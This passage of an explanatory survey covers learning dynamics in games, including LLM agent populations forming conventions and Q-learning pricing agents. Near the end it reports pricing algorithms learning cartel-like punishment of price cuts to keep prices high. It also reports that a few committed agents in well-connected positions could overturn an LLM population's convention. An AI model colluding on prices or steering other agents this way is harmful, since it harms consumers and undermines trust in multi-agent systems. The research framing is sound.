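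Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control that removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a language model rewriting prompts may push them in a particular direction even without selection, unlike the random mutations of evolutionary theory. The same thing could have happened in an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents passed on advice about a game of giving over ten generations. Cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running GPT-4o, but the experiment had no such control, so selection may not have been the cause.

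Which strategies spread also depends on whether success is judged by individual or by group. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts collapsed into defection when individual agents competed, but remained prosocial when groups competed. When groups compete, a cooperative prompt gains from the cooperation of others in its group, much as it would from meeting its own copies.

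## When does learning cycle instead of settling down?

In matching pennies, learners' average play converges even though their play keeps changing. In some other games, the average keeps changing too. Lloyd Shapley published the first example of such a game in 1964. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026), his example overturned a widespread belief that learning was the natural justification for Nash equilibrium.

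### Shapley's game

*Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) simulates a version of Shapley's game that amounts to rock-paper-scissors with unusual payoffs. The winner earns 2, the loser earns 1, and both earn nothing if they tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability and earn 1 a round on average. Suppose both players follow fictitious play, starting with rock against scissors, and a player switches when two actions look equally good.

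| Phase | Row shows | Column shows | Winner | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | Row | 1 |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | Column | 2 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | Row | 6 |
| 4 | Scissors | Rock | Column | 15 |
| 5 | Paper | Rock | Row | 39 |
| 6 | Paper | Scissors | Column | 99 |
| 7 | Rock | Scissors | Row | 252 |
| 8 | Rock | Paper | Column | 642 |

The loser could win by switching at once, but it waits until another move has a higher total over all past rounds. When phase 4 begins, scissors would have earned the row player a total of 16, and paper 1. Each further round against rock adds 1 to scissors and 2 to paper, so paper needs 15 rounds to catch up. During those 15 rounds, rock builds up a lead of 39 over scissors in the column player's totals, so the column player takes 39 rounds to give up rock in phase 5.

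Each phase soon lasts about 2.55 times as long as the one before, and by its end it makes up about 61% of all rounds so far. The frequencies of the players' moves therefore can't converge. In Ganzfried's simulation, one player's frequencies were 31%, 60% and 9% after 100,000 rounds, and 39%, 6% and 55% after a million. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the frequencies do converge, because the phases grow so slowly that each is a shrinking share of the history.

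The players do better on this cycle than in equilibrium. Because they never tie, their payoffs add up to 3 a round instead of 2, and each player's long-run average payoff stays between about 1.28 and 1.72.

Ganzfried also tried 100,000 random starting mixtures, and about a third of them led to the equilibrium frequencies. From one of these starts, the two players reach those frequencies by rotating through all three actions. Like the players in the first section who wanted to differ but always matched, they choose the same action as each other in every round and earn nothing.

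Biggar and Papadimitriou identify which cycles are stable, meaning that play still follows them after a small disturbance. They draw an arrow from one combination of actions to another whenever a single player can make the switch without lowering their own payoff. In Shapley's game, the arrows link the six combinations without a tie into a loop that no arrow leaves, because the winner can't gain by switching and the loser gains only by switching to the winning action. They prove that any such loop is stable, whatever the exact payoffs, under both replicator dynamics and the continuous version of fictitious play. More generally, a cycle is stable under one of these dynamics exactly when it is stable under the other, and an efficient algorithm can check whether any given cycle is stable.

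Under fictitious play, whether the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium depends on the length of the cycle. They do on stable cycles of four action combinations, as in matching pennies. They don't on longer cycles if the game has two players and an interior equilibrium, in which both players use all their actions. Learners who give more weight to recent rounds go round a cycle at a steady pace, so their averages converge, but not necessarily to an equilibrium.

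### Orbits in zero-sum games

Many no-regret rules, including exponential weights, belong to a family called follow the regularized leader. At each moment, the player chooses the mixture that maximizes total payoff so far minus a penalty for lopsided mixtures. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a result for the whole family in continuous time. In two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, play from almost every starting point comes back arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. Mathematicians call this Poincaré recurrence.

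The proof follows the players' running totals for each action, or rather the differences between them. What an action earns depends on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own, so a player's totals have no direct effect on their own growth. This means that a cloud of starting points can change shape as it moves but always keeps the same volume. The cloud also can't drift off to infinity, because one quantity never changes. For exponential weights it is

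$$G = -\sum_i \sum_a x^*_{i,a} \ln x_{i,a},$$

where $x^*$ is the equilibrium and $x$ the current strategies. $G$ measures how far the players are from equilibrium, so they never get any closer. A cloud that keeps its volume in a limited space must eventually overlap its earlier positions, which is the idea behind Poincaré's theorem.

In matching pennies, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the row and column players show heads. A constant $G$ means that $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ is constant. If play starts at $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the product stays at 0.04. The column player moves towards tails to avoid matching, and the row player follows. Play passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), then returns to (0.8, 0.5).

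The averages still converge because the orbit is a closed loop. The row player's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise at a rate proportional to $2q-1$. They return to their starting value after each full loop, so $2q-1$ averages zero over the loop and $q$ averages one half. The same argument applies to $p$. It requires the players to keep moving around the equilibrium, and they have vanishing regret while they do.

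Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon every action that no equilibrium uses and keep moving among the rest. They settle permanently only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always plays the same action.

Real algorithms move in discrete steps, which take the players further from equilibrium. With a learning rate of 0.1, one round of exponential weights from (0.8, 0.5) lowers the product from 0.04 to 0.0399, which puts the players on a slightly wider orbit. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that players who update on each other's exact mixtures in this way spiral outwards to the edge of the strategy space.

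Recurrence extends beyond zero-sum games. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games*, consider games that have positive weights $\mu_{i,b}$, one for each action $b$ of each player $i$, such that for every combination of actions $a$

$$\sum_i \sum_b \mu_{i,b}\left[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b, a_{-i})\right] = 0.$$

In such a harmonic game, if one player could gain by leaving a combination of strategies, another would lose by leaving it, and the weighted gains and losses cancel. Two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium are harmonic, as are many games with more players. Continuous-time follow the regularized leader is recurrent in every harmonic game. Any game is the sum of a potential game, where interests align, and a harmonic game, where they conflict. Shapley's game has both parts, because both players want to avoid ties but only one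 can win.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

Perhaps a better rule would reach equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ruled this out for a large class. They call a process uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs:

$$\dot x_i = F_i(x;\, u_i).$$

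Replicator dynamics are uncoupled, as is any pricing algorithm that doesn't know its rivals' profits. The theorem states that no smooth uncoupled process of this form converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if every game in question has exactly one equilibrium and all their payoffs are nearly the same. (It also requires convergence near the equilibrium to be exponentially fast.)

The proof is short for a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each choose one of two actions. Player 1 earns 1 by differing from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone mixes evenly. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can create a new equilibrium in which player 1 uses its first action 51% of the time while the others still mix evenly. A process that always finds the equilibrium must keep player 1 at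 51% when the others mix evenly. But player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so it must also stay at 51% in the original game when the others mix evenly. The same is true of 52%, 49% and so on, so player 1 has no tendency to return to 50%. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, which means its eigenvalues sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts, as stability would require.

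The theorem does not rule out convergence in zero-sum and potential games, because there a player can infer enough about the others' payoffs from its own. Uncoupled processes, such as no-swap-regret learning, can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. The theorem also covers only deterministic processes without memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that random experimentation and a memory of two rounds are enough to reach an equilibrium in fixed actions whenever one exists. Each player repeats its action if nobody changed theirs between the last two rounds and its own was a best response. Otherwise it chooses at random. This is closer to blind search than to learning, and it could take very long in a large game.

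*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proved that under continuous-time follow the regularized leader, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone loses by it, which excludes all mixed equilibria. Asymptotic stability means that play starting nearby stays nearby and eventually converges. The theorem holds for any number of players and all but exceptional games, but it doesn't cover averages of play over time. The proof again uses volume, since a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point in the interior. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria do attract these learners, so strict equilibria are exactly the ones they can reliably reach.

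*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) shows that learning can fail to reach equilibrium even when players can see everyone's payoffs. It considers every continuous, deterministic process in which current strategies alone determine future ones. In a two-player game with three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop, any such process must do at least one of three things from some starting point: cycle, settle on something that isn't an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium. Otherwise, everything would flow onto the loop and stay there, which is topologically impossible because the loop has a hole and the space of strategies doesn't.

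The paper's summary of this theorem, that in some games any dynamics fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium, is too strong. A process that moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium reaches it from any starting point. It violates the paper's requirement only because it moves away from the other equilibria on the loop. Milionis and colleagues show that games without such degenerate features do have a process that meets the requirement, by moving towards one equilibrium and stopping if it reaches another. But the target equilibrium has to be computed beforehand, which is the hard problem. The paper's extension to approximate equilibria covers a non-negligible set of games, but it requires that play can remain at every approximate equilibrium, and many of these games have a process that reaches an exact one.

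### How common are cycles?

A simple calculation suggests that cycles are common in large games. Suppose two players with $n$ actions each take turns best-responding, and all payoffs are independent random numbers. Until play repeats itself, each new best response is equally likely to be any of the player's $n$ actions. Play reaches an equilibrium if that action is the one the player is already using, and enters a cycle if it is one the player used earlier and gave up. With more actions, play tends to run longer before either happens, so there are more old actions to return to. Play ends at an equilibrium 87.5% of the time with 2 actions each, about 40% with 15, and about 17% with 100.

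Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer found in 2019 that such cycles also become more frequent as the players' payoffs become more opposed. The cycles predicted when six learning rules, including fictitious play and replicator dynamics, would fail to converge. In 2023 Heinrich and colleagues showed that in large random games with more than two players, players who best-respond in a fixed order almost never reach an equilibrium in fixed actions, whereas players who move in random order almost always do if one exists.

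Some learners never repeat themselves. In chaotic play, tiny differences in the starting strategies grow until the paths are unrelated, so nobody can predict the strategies far ahead. This can happen with only three actions per player. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) shows that changing one number in the payoffs of Shapley's game can turn its regular cycle into chaos.

Tobias Galla and Farmer looked for chaos in two-player games with many actions and random payoffs, in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011). Their learners used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that fits human play in simple games reasonably well. Each action has a score $Q_a$, and in every round

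$$Q_a \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_a + u_a, \qquad x_a \propto e^{\beta Q_a},$$

where $u_a$ is what the action would have earned on average. With $\alpha = 0$ the learner weights all past rounds equally, as in replicator dynamics, and with $\alpha = 1$ it remembers only the last one. Learners with short memories or weak responses to payoffs settled down. With long memories, strong responses and opposed interests, they cycled or became chaotic. Farmer and Galla then worked with James Sanders on games with more players, in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016). The range of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for which learning settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

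These results describe games with no structure, but many economic games are highly structured. In the two-seller market from the first section, successive best responses starting from the monopoly price of 1.925 are 1.662, 1.555, 1.508 and 1.488. Sellers who best-respond to each other's current price approach the Nash price of 1.473 smoothly.

### The Edgeworth price cycle

When products are identical, prices can cycle instead of settling down. Francis Edgeworth described this cycle in 1897 for firms with limited capacity. Suppose two firms sell to 100 buyers, each of whom will pay up to 10 for one unit. Production costs nothing, but each firm can serve at most 60 buyers. The firm with the lower price sells 60 units and the other sells 40. If their prices are equal, each sells 50. The firms take turns choosing whole-number prices, and each maximizes its immediate profit.

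| Rival's price | Profit from undercutting by 1 | Profit from matching | Profit from charging 10 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 540 | 500 | 500 | 9 |
| 9 | 480 | 450 | 400 | 8 |
| 8 | 420 | 400 | 400 | 7 |
| 7 | 360 | 350 | 400 | 10 |

The firms therefore choose prices of 10, 9, 8, 7, 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on. Undercutting wins 20 extra buyers, but once prices are low enough, charging the remaining 40 buyers the maximum earns more. If the firms set prices in steps of a hundredth, the fall takes more than 300 moves, while the rise still takes one. Researchers look for this saw-tooth pattern in simulated Q-learners and in retail petrol prices.

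Prices can cycle even when firms have learned to play an equilibrium. In 1988 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analyzed patient firms that take turns setting prices and have no capacity limits, and showed that a price cycle can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. When the price is close to cost, each firm would like the other to raise its price first, so each randomizes between raising its own price and waiting.

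### Making learners settle

The simplest remedy is the optimistic update from the section on regret, which counts the latest payoffs a second time as a forecast of the next ones. On an orbit the payoffs keep shifting, so a player who relies only on past totals reacts late and drifts outwards. Adding the forecast corrects for this delay and turns the path inwards. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) proves that in two-player zero-sum games, networks of such games, and potential games, optimistic learners come within $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Legacci and colleagues prove convergence in all harmonic games for a family of updates that includes optimistic ones.

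These guarantees assume that players learn what each action would have earned against the opponent's exact mixture. In a market, they see only what the opponent actually did. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) shows that this can keep strategies from reliably converging to equilibrium in games like matching pennies, where each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is fully mixed. The result applies when both players use rules whose regret per round falls at the best possible rate, $t^{-1/2}$, and which respond in a consistent direction to the opponent's average play. It also covers optimistic versions of these rules.

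Chance variation in the opponent's play can keep a learner's strategy from settling down. Suppose the opponent already flips a fair coin. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. Exponential weights with a learning rate of 1/100 responds to a gap of that size by choosing one side 88% of the time. If the learning rate falls as $t^{-1/2}$, the typical swing never shrinks. The algorithms in the first section whose current strategies converge when they learn from observed play must violate at least one of the paper's conditions.

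Adding a penalty to the payoffs is more robust. DeepMind researchers needed such a method because neural networks are hard to average, so a guarantee about average play is of little use to them. In Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, each player in a zero-sum game pays a cost for moving away from a reference strategy $\mu$, and its opponent receives that amount:

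$$r_i - \eta \ln\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\mu_i(a_i)} + \eta \ln\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\mu_{-i}(a_{-i})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the current strategy and $\eta$ is the size of the penalty. The distance from equilibrium, which was constant on the orbits above, now shrinks until play settles on the equilibrium of the altered game. To reach an equilibrium of the original game, Perolat and colleagues make that equilibrium the new reference strategy and start again. The successive solutions converge to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games, including those with hidden information, and networks of such games.

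DeepMind later used this method to train DeepNash, which won 42 of 50 ranked games of Stratego against expert human players in 2022. League training instead counters cycling by keeping old opponents around, but that may not always be necessary. In 2025 Max Rudolph and colleagues compared training methods for games with hidden information over thousands of runs. Methods based on fictitious play or on growing collections of policies did no better than ordinary policy gradients with a bonus for randomizing.

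More exploration also stabilizes learning. In the version of Shapley's game above, learners who choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$ return to the even mixture after a small disturbance once $\tau$ exceeds 1/2. This doesn't require much randomness. At $\tau = 1/2$, a player certain of facing paper would still choose scissors 87% of the time. Aamal Hussain, Francesco Belardinelli and Piliouras proved in 2023 that in any game, enough exploration makes the continuous version of Q-learning converge to a single resting point. In Galla and Farmer's model, $\alpha/\beta$ corresponds to $\tau$, which is why forgetful learners settled there. But players who explore this much keep making mistakes, like the Q-learners that sometimes cooperated in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

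## When a game has several equilibria, which one does learning reach?

Learners reach an equilibrium more easily when they gain by matching each other than when their interests conflict. But a coordination game has several equilibria, and learners can end up in a bad one.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone.

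| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both hunters choose stag and another in which both choose hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because both hunters earn more there. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, a hunter expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced both terms in 1988.

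In a large population where a share $p$ hunts stag, stag earns $4p$ on average and hare earns 3, so the tipping point is 75%. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Here the stag basin runs from 75% to 100% and the hare basin from 0% to 75%.

Two learners who face only each other are even less likely to reach the stag equilibrium. If both follow the replicator equation from random starting probabilities of hunting stag, they end up hunting stag about 16% of the time. In 6% of cases, both start above 75%, and they always reach stag. In the other 10%, one learner starts below 75% but rises above it before the other falls below it.

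### Rare mistakes

A population that never makes mistakes stays with whichever convention it reaches first. In 1990 Dean Foster and Peyton Young asked what happens if small mistakes never quite stop. The population then moves back and forth between conventions forever, and the share of time it spends at each one no longer depends on where it started. A state $x$ is stochastically stable if that share, $\mu^\varepsilon(x)$, doesn't vanish as the mistake rate $\varepsilon$ goes to zero:

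$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \mu^{\varepsilon}(x) > 0.$$

The stable convention is the one that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave. Suppose each of 20 hunters best-responds every round to what the other 19 just did, but does the opposite with probability $\varepsilon$. If everyone hunts stag and four hunters err, each of the remaining 16 sees 15 others hunting stag. Stag would pay $4 \times 15/19 \approx 3.16$, more than hare, so all 20 hunt stag the next round. If five err, each of the remaining 15 sees only 14 others hunting stag. Stag would then pay 2.95, less than hare, so they switch, and two rounds after the mistakes everyone hunts hare. Leaving the hare convention takes 16 simultaneous mistakes, because only then does every hunter see at least 15 others hunting stag.

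| Mistake rate | Average wait to leave stag | Average wait to leave hare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 rounds | 3 × 10¹² rounds |
| 5% | 390 rounds | 2 × 10¹⁷ rounds |
| 1% | 730,000 rounds | 2 × 10²⁸ rounds |

For small $\varepsilon$, the chance of leaving stag in any round is proportional to $\varepsilon^5$ and the chance of leaving hare to $\varepsilon^{16}$. As mistakes become rarer, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved that the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria. That same year, Young published a method that also handles games with more than two conventions, where the easiest path from one to another may pass through a third.

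*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) applies this reasoning to learners who care about risk as well as average payoffs, again comparing how hard it is to escape each of the two conventions. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that when risk attitudes differ within a population, a polarized equilibrium can also appear, in which each group sticks to its own action. In the stag hunt, risk-lovers might keep hunting stag while everyone else hunts hare.

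### How long selection takes

The theory correctly describes the long run, but the waits in the table show that the long run can be too far away to observe. With 200 hunters and a 1% mistake rate, a population that starts on stag leaves it only when 50 hunters make mistakes in the same round, which takes about $10^{53}$ rounds.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, shows that selection can be much faster when players interact only with a few neighbours, though he accepts that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone can meet anyone. Suppose the 200 hunters stand in a ring and each plays only with the two beside it. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and the other hunting hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so a single hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make it switch. If two adjacent hunters err together, hare spreads by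 one hunter on each side per round and covers the ring in 99 rounds. At a 1% mistake rate, some adjacent pair errs together about once every 50 rounds. A cluster of stag hunters in a hare population shrinks from both ends.

Selection also depends on how mistake rates vary with the state of the population. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that a suitable choice of rates for each state can make any strict equilibrium prevail. Suppose hunters err at rate $\varepsilon$ when the population hunts hare, but only at rate $\varepsilon^4$ when it hunts stag, perhaps because they are more careful when they are doing well. The chance of leaving stag is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{20}$ and the chance of leaving hare to $\varepsilon^{16}$, so stag prevails when $\varepsilon$ is small.

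Defenders of the original result reply that mistake rates are not arbitrary. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2002 that the risk-dominant equilibrium still prevails if players can reduce their mistakes by making an effort, and so try harder to avoid mistakes that would lose them more. In the stag hunt, a player who makes a lone mistake loses 1 when everyone else hunts stag and 3 when everyone else hunts hare, so this effort makes hare even harder to leave. The reply is convincing for players who weigh losses in this way, but software may not, so its mistake rates have to be measured.

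### Reinforcement learners in the stag hunt

*Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017) studies simple reinforcement learners whose step sizes and random perturbations shrink towards zero. Their play concentrates on Nash equilibria in a class of coordination games that includes the stag hunt, once a constant is added to make every payoff positive. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium.

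Reinforcement learners usually begin by choosing almost at random, so each initially faces the undecided opponent used to define risk dominance. Hare earns more than stag against that opponent, so both learners move towards hare.

Exploration favours hare as well. Consider two Q-learners that value only the current payoff, with the learning rate of 0.15 from the pricing simulations. They hunt stag together, and each values stag at 4 and hare at 3. If one explores hare in two consecutive rounds, its partner's estimate for stag falls to 3.4 and then to 2.89, and the partner switches to hare. To switch from hare to stag, a learner that values stag at 0 needs nine successful stag hunts in a row. While both learners prefer hare, each success requires them to explore stag in the same round.

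Experiments with neural networks have found the same tendency. In 2017 Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer trained agents in several games of this type, some played from raw pixels. Standard learners often ended at the safe, inefficient outcome. Training even one agent to value its partner's reward made the efficient outcome more likely. If both hunters maximize their combined payoff, the tipping point falls from 75% to 37.5%, so learners who start by choosing at random move towards stag.

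Zhenggang Tang and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2021. They trained agents in copies of a game with randomly altered payoffs, some of which made cooperation less risky, then continued training the most promising agents in the original game. This works because agents that start in the stag basin continue to cooperate as they learn.

### Partners who trained apart

Agents that learn together can settle on an arbitrary convention that a stranger doesn't know. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. Each player earns 1 if they match on any of nine levers, 0.9 if they match on the tenth, and nothing if they don't match. In self-play, agents learn to pick one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. But if separate training runs are equally likely to end at any of the nine, two agents from different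 runs match one time in nine on average.

The tenth lever is the only one that agents who have never met can both identify. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent as though its partner may have relabelled any interchangeable actions. During this training, picking one of the nine better levers earns 1/9 on average, so the agent learns to pick the tenth, which earns 0.9 with any partner who reasons the same way.

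Agents trained separately can coordinate very badly in more complex games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, one type of agent scored about 24 with its training partners but only about 2.5 with agents from other runs of the same algorithm. Other-play, combined with an extra training task, raised the score with agents from other runs to about 22. Pricing agents face a similar difficulty when matched with agents they did not train with, as do bargainers who have learned different conventions.

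### Naming games with language models

Copies of a language model share a past before they meet, because they had the same training. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether such agents form conventions on their own. Each population had 24 copies of one model, and the simulation repeatedly drew two at random. Each of the two chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention a population.

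With each of the four models tested, agents in each population agreed on one letter. Three of the models took at most 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. A round had as many pairings as there were agents. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did agents choosing from 26 letters.

Every letter had the same payoff, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favoured any of them. Yet populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had no detectable preference at the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. The agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, indistinguishable from an even split, but 56.3% of the time by their third, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. After two failed matches, an agent that had played M and then Q chose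 M next 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Each small advantage made M more common in other agents' memories, so they chose it more often too.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended this to much larger populations. They recorded a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate agents. Above a certain population size, every run that reached consensus settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Random early choices can determine the outcome in a small population, but their effects average out in a large one, so every run follows the same path into the same basin of attraction.

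Interaction can reverse an individual preference. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical initial preferences.

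### Do the agents already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may simply be reproducing published research. They showed 14 models the rules and asked what the game was. Most recognized a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as a good strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge.

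In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that recognizing the game doesn't reveal which letter will win. The models also treated the game as having a single opponent. If agents in a population always stuck to their first successful letter, they would not reach agreement, because different pairs start with different letters.

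Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested how much agreement depends on what the agents already share. Conventions formed in 10 of 12 small open models. In five of them, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, these five took 75 to 129 interactions to form a convention instead of 50, but they still agreed on the same name. Training had given them a common preference for that name, and they needed some interaction to coordinate on it. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists, so the order of the names can't explain their results.

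Small changes can also prevent agreement. Presenting a character description as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 populations that formed a convention from 90% to zero. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents each interacted with three fixed neighbours. More rival conventions survived when agents remembered ten interactions than when they remembered two. Agents that linked different clusters did worst, because their neighbours used different letters.

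### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues let a population agree on one of two letters, then added committed agents that always used the other. If ordinary agents instead simply chose whichever letter most of their last five partners had used, committed agents would need to make up about 16.5% of a large population to overturn the convention. In other theoretical models the figure ranges from 10% to 40%, and in an experiment with people it was about 25%.

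The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention varied much more widely among the language models, from 2% for one Llama 3 convention to 67% for one Llama 2 convention. Within a model, the letter that populations usually settled on when starting from scratch was harder to overturn. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven models. Two switched conventions with a minority of 20%, and five needed at least 30%, but these figures are rough because he tested only a few minority sizes.

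*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of local interaction, using the same recorded choice probabilities for up to 100,000 agents. The results only partly resemble Ellison's. Agents with four fixed partners sometimes took up to 12 times as long to agree as agents who could meet anyone, because neighbouring groups kept using different words. For most models, though, local interaction made established conventions easier to overturn. The median threshold for the stronger word fell from 29% to 13% with Phi-4, but rose from 24% to 31% with Llama.

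Committed agents had the most influence in well-connected positions. In the most uneven network, the median threshold was 3% when they occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least-connected ones. An attacker could therefore change a convention with few well-connected agents, without hacking any of the others.

### Exploration, pretraining and the theory

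Exploration resembles the mistakes in the theory when its rate is small and constant. But Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms explore less over time, so their exploration mainly determines which basin of attraction they enter. Eventually they explore too rarely to move between conventions, so the theory's long-run prediction doesn't apply.

Language models do keep making mistakes, but at rates that depend on the convention, as in Bergin and Lipman's objection. The Llama 3.1 agents switched to M 1.1% of the time after two successful interactions with Q, but switched to Q only 0.1% of the time after two with M. Populations that started in full agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. Counting mistakes as if all were equally likely would leave out this difference.

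Pretraining plays much of the role that history plays in the theory. It gives copies of a model the same starting point, and often the same convention, before they interact. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) separates this built-in bias from the pull of the majority in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The majority's pull was usually at least as strong in larger groups as in smaller ones, while the bias tended to be weaker. It may therefore be harder for a larger group to leave a convention that its members would not have chosen individually.

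Developers can also try to leave the game with only one equilibrium. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, argue that teams of language-model agents often fail because their members work in different ways, for example when some divide up a task while others debate it. They add a reward for randomizing that, under certain conditions, leaves a single equilibrium. Their method raised average scores on reasoning and planning tasks by 4.3 percentage points with frozen models and 8.5 with fine-tuning.

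A unique equilibrium isn't necessarily a good one, however. If stag hunters explore with softmax, like the Q-learners in earlier sections, the stag equilibrium disappears once the temperature $\tau$ exceeds about 0.28. In the only equilibrium left at that point, almost everyone hunts hare.

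## Why do Q-learning agents in simulated markets settle on high prices?

The two-seller market from the first section also has many equilibria, with prices from the competitive 1.473 up to the monopoly level of 1.925. Several research groups have confirmed that Q-learners usually end up much closer to the monopoly price, but the groups disagree about why. The learners may keep prices up by punishing price cuts, as a cartel does, or they may never find out that cutting prices would raise their profits.

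### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. At the start, the entries in a firm's table showed what each price would earn against a rival that picked prices at random. A session ended when neither firm's preferred price had changed for any of the 225 possible pairs of last-round prices in 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached this point, taking from about 400,000 to several million rounds.

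Average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. With the settings given in the first section, the figure was 85%. Under those settings, the two firms settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. The rest ended in price cycles, mostly two rounds long.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of firms that had finished learning and forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. Both firms then followed their learned strategies again. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The firm forced to cut its price lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more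 than 95% of cases.

This looks like a cartel's punishment, with a price war followed by a return to high prices. The learners never adopted grim trigger strategies, which punish a deviation forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that random exploration during training would soon have triggered the punishment and left both firms stuck in it.

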